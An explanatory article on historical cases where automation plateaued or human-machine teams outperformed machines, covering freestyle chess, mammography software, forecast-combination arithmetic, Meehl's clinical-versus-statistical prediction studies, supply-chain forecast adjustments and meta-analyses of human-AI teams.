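# Historical cases where automation plateaued and human experts regained an edge

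## What counts as a plateau, a reversal or a human-machine team

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, medical imaging, trading, manufacturing and customer service, machines caught up with experts, or people expected them to. Then progress stopped, or an expert found a way to win again, or the best results came from a person and a machine working together. These cases differ from the usual account of automation, in which a machine starts out worse than skilled people, catches up and then overtakes them, and they move on to something else.

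The best-known case is in chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, convincing many people that machines had surpassed humans at the game. In June 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire won an online tournament that allowed entrants any help they liked. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they ran ordinary chess programs on three computers and beat a grandmaster's team in the final. Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, had two entries, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The result suggests that people were still useful in chess after Deep Blue's win, but it doesn't show whether the two amateurs added anything to their computers' moves.

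### Four patterns that share a name

When people say that humans "regained an edge", they may mean any of four things.

A *stall*, or plateau, occurs when a machine's performance stops improving below or near expert level. Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) is a likely example. Years after the software was approved, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) found that American radiologists were no more accurate with it than without it (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). They measured the accuracy of radiologists using the software, not of the software alone. A score can also level off because it is already close to the highest the task allows.

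A *strict reversal* requires that the machine was measurably ahead of unaided experts on a task and that experts later moved ahead of it on the same task. The nearest case is from the board game Go. Playing without computer help, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top program, according to *Human games*, a page of game records. Pelrine had studied the games of a second program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained to exploit a weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program loses to amateurs. The case is therefore a reversal if the task is beating the particular program Pelrine played, but probably not if the task is playing Go well.

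The 2005 chess tournament looks like part of a *team phase*, a period in which a person and a machine giving one joint answer (a "centaur" in chess) beat both the unaided expert and the machine alone. Such a phase can end. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that by June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own had come first in the qualifying stage of the same series.

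Finally, a *retreat* occurs when an organisation withdraws automation and brings people back, regardless of how accurate either is. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on vehicle quality in June 2026 after its automated systems disappointed. A retreat is a management decision. A company may withdraw a machine because it was inaccurate, because customers disliked it or because it cost too much to run. A company may also keep a poor machine for years.

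### Expert, machine and team

Telling these patterns apart requires scores for the unaided expert, the machine alone with nobody changing its output, and the team. All three scores should come from the same cases. If a doctor hands the easy scans to the machine and keeps the hard ones, the doctor's raw score will look worse than the machine's even if the two would be equally accurate on the same scans.

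*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets the comparison out formally. Take a set of cases with known true answers, record what the human, the AI and the team each predicted for every case, and measure the error, or loss, of each. Call the losses L(human), L(AI) and L(team). The team achieves *complementarity* when

L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes explicit that the team has to do better than the human or the machine, whichever does better alone, so a tie isn't enough.

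Many studies check only whether the team beats the unaided expert. This is a much weaker test than whether the team also beats the machine alone, because a team can pass it even if the expert contributes nothing. Suppose an expert gets 70 of 100 cases right and a machine gets 85. An expert who sees the machine's answers and copies them all scores 85, fifteen more than before. Suppose instead that the expert *overrides* the machine, replacing its answer with another, in ten cases. Three of the overrides fix a mistake and seven spoil a correct answer, so the team gets 81. That is eleven more than the expert alone but four fewer than the machine alone.

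*Human contribution* is the name for what matters here: the team's score minus the score of the machine alone, on the same cases. It is zero for the expert who copies and minus four for the one who overrides. Wherever the person has the last word on each case, the arithmetic reduces to

human contribution = (mistakes fixed − correct answers spoiled) / number of cases.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, stops this number from rising but never makes it negative. A team does worse than its own machine when people override the machine's correct answers.

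Published experiments have found both gains and losses from teaming people with machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a set of tests that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which an AI that gave explanations reportedly improved people's decisions. In the studies it tabulated, the AI alone would have done better than the team.

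| Task | Unaided person | Machine alone | Team | Human contribution | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | −12.4 points | Bansal and colleagues |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | −2 points | Bansal and colleagues |

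In every row the team beats the unaided person. Only in the bird images does it beat the machine. (Many of the participants in these experiments were online crowdworkers, so the first column is a low bar for the word "expert".)

A period doesn't count as a team phase just because the human improves on the machine's score. If an expert scores 90, a machine 70 and the two together 80, the expert has raised the machine's score by ten points but would have scored ten points higher alone.

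When a study lacks one of the scores needed to judge a human-machine team, it is usually the score for the machine working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI and collected 1,955 measured effects, of which only 171 came with a test of the AI by itself. For the rest, nobody can calculate the human contribution. The omission is sometimes reasonable. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 review, where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the practical question is whether the tool helps the person who will decide anyway.

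### Sensitivity and specificity

A single accuracy figure is misleading when one of the answers is rare. If 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a machine that clears everybody is right 99% of the time but finds no cancers. Medical studies therefore report both *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases flagged, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases cleared.

Of those 1,000 women, a radiologist might flag 8 of the 10 with cancer and clear 891 of the 990 without it, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The other 99 healthy women would come back for tests they didn't need. A machine might flag 9 of the 10 cancers but clear only 792 of the healthy women, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It would find one more cancer but raise 99 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and no formula for accuracy can settle that.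 Raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, so a claim that a machine "finds more cancers" means little without its specificity.

In the mammography study that illustrates a stall, Lehman and colleagues measured sensitivity at 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it. An earlier study, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after seven clinical sites adopted such software, which means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without breast cancer.

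Neither study scored the software by itself, but a small one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, did. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With the software's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, while the share of healthy cases they wrongly recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software alone marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases (51.6%), but it also marked something on 82% of the healthy ones. If every mark is counted as a recall, its specificity was 18%, against about 76% for the team. On these figures, the human contribution was roughly −10 points of sensitivity and +58 of specificity, because the radiologists dismissed some real cancers that the software had marked, along with many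 false marks.

### Three traps

A strict reversal needs side-by-side measurements of expert and machine on two occasions, with the order changing in between, because both can change. Lehman and colleagues published in 2015, on mammograms from 2003 to 2009, so anyone who cites their result against a current system is comparing today's radiologists with a machine that is at least seventeen years old. The same program can also vary in strength with its settings. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without look-ahead search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that the same network with 4,096 steps of search per move is much stronger than the best humans. Experts also change, by learning from the machine or by losing unaided skill through relying on it (*deskilling*).

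Employment is a poor guide to accuracy. Radiologists used detection software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised what it paid for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues found no gain in accuracy to explain the increase. Hiring can mislead in the other direction. According to Illingworth, IBM is tripling its graduate recruitment while its automated human-resources agent answers 94% of queries. Neither figure measures whether the agent answers better than a person would. Wages, demand, regulation and payment rules all affect head counts, and can do so without any change in accuracy.

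Finally, reversals are easier to remember than cases where automation lasted. Companies that rehire the people they replaced make good stories, and articles such as IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) collect them, usually citing Ford and the payments company Klarna. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some surveys roughly a third of companies rehired some workers or regretted replacing them, which means about two-thirds did neither. Whole fields are overlooked for the same reason. Pocket calculators permanently took over arithmetic, so no one writes about human calculators making a comeback. Chess is partly such a case, since the last major match between a leading player and a program took place in 2006 and programs on phones can now beat the strongest players.

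Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble the way people use AI at work. About 85% of the effects in their 2024 review came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. A collection of cases in which automation faltered is also selective. It can show how automation falters but not how often, because it leaves out the cases in which automation succeeded.

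### What each kind of evidence can measure

Tournaments give clear results under common rules, and they allow a direct comparison of teams and unaided programs when both enter. But they measure success against particular opponents, which is not always the same as skill. The program that beats KataGo, for example, loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat. Tournaments are also a poor way to judge how much each member contributed to a team's result. Kasparov told ChessBase that "Only the moves they played count" when asked whether the 2005 winners might have had secret help.

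Weather services keep archives of model predictions, the forecasts their forecasters issued and the weather that followed, often for the same places and days over many years. Researchers can use these archives to calculate the human contribution directly and track it over time. The archives are better for measuring accuracy and *skill*, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, than for measuring usefulness. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, but it may still help the forecaster a good deal.

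Clinical studies report sensitivity and specificity, but how to interpret the results depends on the study's design. In some studies, radiologists read a test set with a far higher share of cancers than a real clinic would see. With the radiologist from the earlier example (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), about 7% of flagged women have cancer when 10 in 1,000 women have the disease, and about 73% do when 250 in 1,000 have it, as in the test set. Other studies record a radiologist's reading before and after the software's marks appear, or compare a clinic with its own past. Lehman and colleagues note that the high sensitivities in early laboratory studies did not lead to more cancers being found in practice. Randomised trials deal with many of these problems, and at the time they could cite one large European trial, which compared a single reader using the software with two readers working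 without it.

Market data give precise returns that are hard to dispute, but those returns reflect luck, fees and risk as well as skill. Traders also adapt to one another, so a method can stop making money because others copied it, even if its predictions are as accurate as ever. Employment and company records can show when and how far employers retreated from automation, but not whether the returning staff were more accurate than the machine, unless both were tested on the same work.

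## When adding a person improves a machine, in theory and in pooled experiments

A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its answers. If a weather forecaster and a computer model each miss tomorrow's temperature by a degree or two, one will sometimes be too high and the other too low, and a blend of the two forecasts will then be closer than either. Whether the person helps depends on how accurate each of them is, how often they make the same mistakes, and how much weight the person's answer gets.

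### Weighting two estimates

The standard way to work this out comes from economic forecasting. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits the first general model for combining forecasts in the best possible proportions to work published in the late 1960s by Reid and by Bates and Granger.

Suppose a machine and a person each estimate tomorrow's temperature, and neither runs too warm or too cold on average (their estimates are *unbiased*). Let s_m be the typical size of the machine's error and s_h the typical size of the person's, both measured as standard deviations. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The team's estimate gives weight w to the person and 1 − w to the machine. The variance of its error (the standard deviation squared) is

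w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h.

Plotted against w, this makes a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

best w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive whenever they differ. The person's weight is therefore positive only if the numerator is, which requires r to be less than s_m/s_h. A person whose errors are twice as large as the machine's should get some weight only if r is below 0.5.

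Suppose the machine is typically off by 1 degree and the person by 2, and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.3. The best weight for the person is 0.4/3.8, or about 0.105, which gives the team a typical error of 0.979 degrees, about 2% lower than the machine's. Because the error curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, adding the person helps only if their weight is below about 0.21. With equal weights, the typical error rises to 1.24 degrees, about 24% higher than the machine's alone.

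Now suppose a better machine has a typical error of half a degree. The person is as good as before and r is still 0.3, but s_m/s_h has fallen to 0.25. The formula now gives the person a weight slightly below zero, so the best non-negative weight is zero and adding the person no longer helps.

On average, for each degree by which the machine's estimate is too warm, the person's is too warm by r·s_h/s_m degrees. With the old machine that is 0.6 degrees, so the person's estimate tends to lie between the machine's and the truth, and adjusting the machine's estimate towards it tends to reduce the error. With the new machine it is 1.2 degrees. The person's estimate now tends to be wrong in the same direction as the machine's and by more, so any adjustment towards it tends to increase the error.

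This example holds r fixed, but in practice r may change as machines improve, depending on which errors the new machine removes. In the starting example, the variance of the machine's error is 1, of which 0.6 can be treated as error it shares with the person and 0.4 as its own. Shared error might come from a stretch of ocean with no weather stations, where both are guessing. If a new satellite gives the machine data from that ocean while the person keeps guessing, the shared part disappears. If engineers instead fix a bug that affected only the machine, only the shared part remains.

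| Case | s_m | r | Best weight for the person | Reduction in the machine's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 2.1% |
| Machine's error halves, r unchanged | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | none |
| Machine sheds the errors it shared with the person | 0.63 | 0 | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| Machine sheds the errors that were its own | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0 | none |

The person's typical error, s_h, is 2 degrees throughout. In the third row, the machine has improved a good deal, but the person helps more than before because the person's errors are no longer correlated with the machine's. So people don't necessarily stop being useful once machines get good enough. But the benefit does eventually become negligible. Even with r at zero, this person can lower the error of a machine with a typical error of 0.1 degrees by only about a tenth of one per cent.

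The way a team works can also raise r. People who see the machine's forecast before making their own tend to move towards it and so repeat its mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which analyses teams using the same correlation term, links this to an older finding by Lorenz and colleagues that social influence reduces the diversity of a group's opinions and can make the group less accurate.

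A real team has to estimate s_m, s_h and r from past forecasts, and with a short record the estimates can be far off. As a result, weights that should be the best often do worse on new data than a plain average, which economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) offers a correction that makes such weights competitive again. A plain average is a sensible choice when the forecasters are about equally good, but a poor one when one is twice as accurate as the other, as the 24% loss above illustrates.

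### Overriding single answers

In many jobs there is nothing to average. A parole board grants parole or refuses it, and a person who disagrees with the machine has to replace its answer. For these cases,

gain = share of cases overridden × (human accuracy − machine accuracy on those cases).

Whether a person improves a machine's results depends on how accurate each is on the cases the person overrides, which may be very different from their overall accuracy. Suppose a machine gets 90% of 1,000 cases right, and a person overrides its answer on 50 cases. Of those 50, the machine was right on 15 (30%), the person is right on 30 (60%), and both are wrong on 5. The overrides therefore add 15 correct answers, which raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 91.5%. This gain would be the same even if the person scored only 75% on the full set.

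Suppose the same person grows more confident and overrides the machine in 100 cases. The machine is right in 60% of them and the person in 30%. The gain is 0.10 × (−0.30), a loss of three percentage points, and the team's accuracy falls to 87%.

As a machine improves, a person's overrides are less likely to help, even if the person's judgement stays the same. Suppose each question has only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong answer always corrects it, and the person reverses 60% of the machine's mistakes but also some of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the person improves accuracy as long as they reverse fewer than about 6.7% of the correct answers. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit drops to about 1.2%. A person who reverses 3% of correct answers therefore helps the first machine but harms the second, because the second makes far fewer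 mistakes to catch and gives about as many correct answers to spoil.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about this long before computers could do people's jobs. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover. In the "clinical" method an expert judges from the facts, while in the "statistical" method someone puts the facts into a formula or table and accepts the result.

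*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes about 20 studies available at the time. In every one, the formula did as well as the experts or better. The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 parolees would behave by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each one had. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors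 did, and men's grades better.

Meehl did allow for an exception, now known as the "broken leg". A formula might give a professor a high chance of going to the cinema on a particular night, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should discard the prediction. No formula will have a term for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it, but a person knows at once that a broken leg makes the trip very unlikely. In terms of the override formula, the machine's accuracy in this case is close to zero and the person's is close to 100%.

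Experts can mistake many things for broken legs. The exception justifies overriding the formula only when the formula omits a nearly decisive fact. An expert who finds a special circumstance in every fifth case is probably overriding a good formula with ordinary opinion.

Later studies came out much as the early ones had. Grove and colleagues statistically combined the results of 136 of them in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's account, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly a tie and 8 favoured the expert. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The 8 exceptions had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or type of expert, and the experts' experience and training made little or no difference. In most of the studies the experts had all the information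 used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more information than the experts.

The experts had extra information in most of these studies, but it seldom put them ahead, which weakens the idea that experts win through what they alone know. Grove and Meehl suspect that this information helped the experts tie in many of the 64 even studies, and that it and chance together explain their 8 wins.

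But these studies mostly compare the expert with the formula, not with a team of the two. They show that s_h is usually at least as large as s_m, but they provide little evidence about r, and the weighting formula shows that a weaker judge can still add something if r is low enough. Grove and Meehl considered the reply that experts "use both" methods and rejected it as a dodge. If the equation predicts that an applicant will fail and the admissions committee predicts success, somebody has to decide which to believe. This is a fair objection to combining the two without a rule, but not to a rule that gives the expert a small fixed weight or permits an override only for a short list of reasons.

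### Sixty thousand company forecasts

The best evidence on what happens when professionals override a formula at work comes from supply chains. Companies use software to forecast next month's sales of each product from past sales. Staff then change the forecast if they think they know better, for example because a promotion is coming. This ought to be a very good case for the broken-leg exception, since the software doesn't account for promotions.

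Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies and compared the software's figure and the adjusted figure with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

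An earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, has the detailed figures. The three companies where adjusting helped made drugs, food and household products, and their staff changed 61% to 92% of the forecasts. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Number | Median error, software alone | Median error, adjusted | Mean error, software alone | Mean error, adjusted |
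|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the mean and the median error. Upward adjustments lowered the median error a little but raised the mean by more than ten points, because some were far too large. The staff were right that these products would sell better than the software predicted, but their adjustments took the median forecast from about 10% too low to about 9% too high. Adjustments half as large would have been much more accurate.

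Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that staff adjustments reduced average error at the three manufacturers by 3.6 percentage points overall. They attribute the mistaken upward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points. That figure seems to count only the forecasts that staff would still have changed. Across all 7,405 forecasts in the table, the gain would have been about 9 points, or two and a half times what the companies achieved.

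Fildes and Goodwin suggest that size matters because managers are warier of making large changes. A manager who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if it goes wrong, and so will probably do it only with solid information, such as a confirmed order. Small changes are often tinkering. One of the companies held 17 review meetings a month, and a consultant told them that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired. The working paper's figures fit this explanation. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half, which is little better than chance.

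Upward adjustments appeared to do badly at the fourth company, a retailer, where they doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's staff had often been estimating how much stock to hold so that the shelves would rarely be empty, which is a larger number than expected sales. The retailer had never written down which of the two its "forecast" was meant to be. Scores for human contribution are meaningful only if the person and the machine are predicting the same thing.

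The manufacturers' gain is also less impressive because the software was easy to beat. It used simple extrapolation, and for the retailer it did worse than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. People could improve on its forecasts because they knew about promotions and price changes that the software had no access to. A system that received the promotion calendar as an input would remove much of that advantage.

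### A hundred experiments with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues studied human-AI teams directly in a 2024 meta-analysis. They found 106 experiments, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 measured effects. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

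On average, the human-machine teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone (g = −0.23), so in the average experiment it would have been better to use only the stronger one.

The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54).

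This loss is surprising given the weighting formula. Adding a weaker member can never hurt a team that weights its members well, because the team can set that member's weight to zero. The loss must therefore come from how people used their influence on the decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That would explain why teams beat the AI at classifying birds but not at spotting fake hotel reviews. People could recognise birds, so they could also tell when the AI had got one wrong, but they were hardly better than chance on the reviews and had no good way of knowing which of the AI's answers to reject.

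This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't prove it. The strength of the AI was not randomly assigned across experiments, and the tasks in the two groups may differ in other ways. The results also varied enormously, mostly because of real differences rather than sampling error, so a team with a stronger AI will not always lose.

The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than their better member when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the result for creation tasks came from only 34 effects and could have been chance. Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it report its confidence, made no clear difference.

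Publication bias probably does not explain the negative average, because journals and researchers would presumably favour experiments in which teamwork succeeded.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the experiments in that review used older kinds of AI, which classify images or predict a category. Generative AI, which writes text and holds conversations, might work better with people. The follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers only experiments with generative AI, and hardly any of its 420 papers were in the first review. The results were much the same. Teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

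The estimated loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that teams are getting worse. The −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, the only ones in which researchers had also tested the AI by itself. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20. The review included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it were probably well behind those available when the review came out.

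In the new findings, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell. When the work is divided, nobody has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Explanations from the AI, which had made no clear difference before, were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads to test in controlled experiments, because they made many comparisons and because experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in several other ways.

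AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for this review. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the first-round screening decisions and found no wrong figures in the data extracted from its sample.

Individual experiments show that people can make a positive contribution with current methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the effect of how well an AI's confidence matches its correctness. Every AI was right 66% of the time, but only some were reliably more confident when they were right. The experiment measured this with AUC, the chance that an AI is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 when the AI's confidence is worthless. For each rise of 0.1 in AUC, the team's margin over its better member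 grew by about two percentage points. A confidence score helps a person choose which answers to override only if it is low when the answer is wrong, which may be why simply displaying confidence made no difference on average in the 2024 review.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clear gain from combining a person with a language model, in a task close to that of the supply-chain forecasters. Participants managed stock in a simulation where a conventional algorithm first recommended an order. Then a person could revise it, a language model could revise it, or the language model revised it and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three scenarios, the version with both scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two (0.484), and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The "human-only" version also included the algorithm's recommendation, so this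 isn't quite a comparison with an unaided expert, but the person did improve on a machine that already combined two methods.

The newer work refines the main result without overturning it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which surveys the field, concludes that where AI is already stronger at a decision task, people have repeatedly lowered its performance unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. The inventory result and the confidence experiment suggest that such design is worth attempting, but neither shows how long a given design will keep helping as the machine improves.

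### Experts at work and people in experiments

Most of these experiments are short. Participants who have never seen the AI before work through a set of cases, often for an online payment. A professional may use the same system for ten years, and that experience could lead to better or worse results than the experiments found.

Professionals may gain more from working with a machine than experiments suggest, partly because they can get information it lacks. Experiments usually show the person and the machine the same material, which rules out broken-leg cases, where the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. At work, a doctor can ask the patient a question, and a demand planner can call the customer. Experience with the tool should also help. Someone who has seen a weather model forecast too much rain for the same valley every spring knows when to override it, but a participant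 who sees only 50 cases has no chance to learn that. In the 2026 review, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which hints that professionals could gain more.

Small experiments can also miss rare failures. Some in the 2024 review used as few as 15 images. If a machine makes a certain gross mistake once in 1,000 cases, an experiment with 50 cases has about a 5% chance of including even one. A person who is there to catch that mistake will appear to add nothing, or to make the results worse, in nearly every such experiment. The average score also treats all mistakes alike, though the rare one may matter most.

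Professionals don't always learn from experience. The manufacturers' staff in the supply-chain study were experienced and had information the software lacked, yet almost a third of their adjustments were in the wrong direction. After one such mistake, a third of their next adjustments were wrong in the same way. Fildes and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor, in which people kept making needless changes to statistical forecasts while a screen showed them that the changes were costing them money. Even after years of working with a machine, a forecaster will learn little if nobody records which overrides worked. In the survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

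Short experiments also can't show change over time, because they measure s_h and r on a single day. Over several years, people may pick up the machine's habits, which raises r, or get out of practice, which raises s_h. They may instead study the machine's answers and improve. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates cannot establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill. Finding out takes records of the same kind of expert working with successive machines over many years.

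## Chess tournaments with human-engine teams

Chess has one of the longest records of this kind. Since 1998, people have played serious games with the help of chess *engines*, programs that calculate moves. Engines have improved enormously since then.

### Deep Blue and the first assisted match

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. He narrowly beat Deep Blue in 1996, but lost the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½ after IBM doubled the machine's processing power. Deep Blue could evaluate about 200 million moves a second. IBM soon ended the project, so there was no third match.

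In 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two programs running on commercially available servers, winning one game and losing one in each. These results weren't a strict reversal, because he was playing different machines and only drew level with them. Kasparov (2010) wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that such matches held little interest before 1994, when computers were too weak, or after 2004, when they were too strong.

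The first engine-assisted match, which was Kasparov's idea, took place in León, Spain, in 1998. Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer at the board. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a match of fast games without computers. With them, the two drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, which are short sequences of forcing moves. Six games are not many, but the result suggests that engines can narrow the gap between two players. It doesn't show whether either player improved on the engine's play, because no engine played alone.

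### The amateurs of 2005

That comparison became possible with "freestyle" chess, in which entrants may use any engines, databases and human helpers. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Each player had 60 to 90 minutes per game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

The two amateurs who won the first tournament, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had American ratings of about 1700 and 1400, typical of club players. Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player should win practically every game. Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their work had three parts.

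They chose the openings. Vladimir Dobrov, their opponent in the final, had prepared well for their main line with White, so they switched to a reserve opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. They were still following their preparation and had more time on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov had to think.

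They also chose between engines. The two would pick a few candidate moves, usually no more than three, divide them up, and compare Shredder's and Fritz's evaluations of each. Sometimes they overrode both engines. On move 23 of the same game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved their queen to force Dobrov to misplace his before advancing the centre pawns.

Finally, they directed the search. An engine looks only a limited number of moves ahead, so it can miss a consequence just beyond that limit (the *horizon effect*). A person can enter a promising line by hand and have the engine start searching from the end of it. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the director of a later tournament, describes a game in which Black had a winning queen check that depended on a rook sacrifice, which paid off only about ten moves later. The Houdini engine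 took 80 minutes to make the check its first choice, and Stockfish took three minutes. When someone entered the check and the obvious moves after it by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. The person playing Black never did this. He trusted the engines, which rated the position as a draw, and missed the win.

### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from the 2005 result that weak players with machines and a good process had beaten a strong computer working alone and, more remarkably, strong players who had machines but a worse process.

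One tournament is limited evidence for this conclusion. The amateurs won the final 2½–1½, with three draws and one win from an opening they had prepared. Nobody had measured the quality of any entrant's "process" beforehand, so a process may be called good only because its users won. The evidence that machines alone were weaker is mixed. Kasparov wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, but an entry using Hydra won the second tournament, in 2006, and a machine playing on its own topped the 2007 qualifying stage.

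*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess, where people choose and tune an engine but leave the moves to it. Ability at ordinary chess no longer predicted success once engines were involved, and was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at working with engines. This makes it less surprising that two club players could beat grandmasters when engines were allowed. But differences among operators don't show that the typical operator improves on the engine, since some may just do less harm than others.

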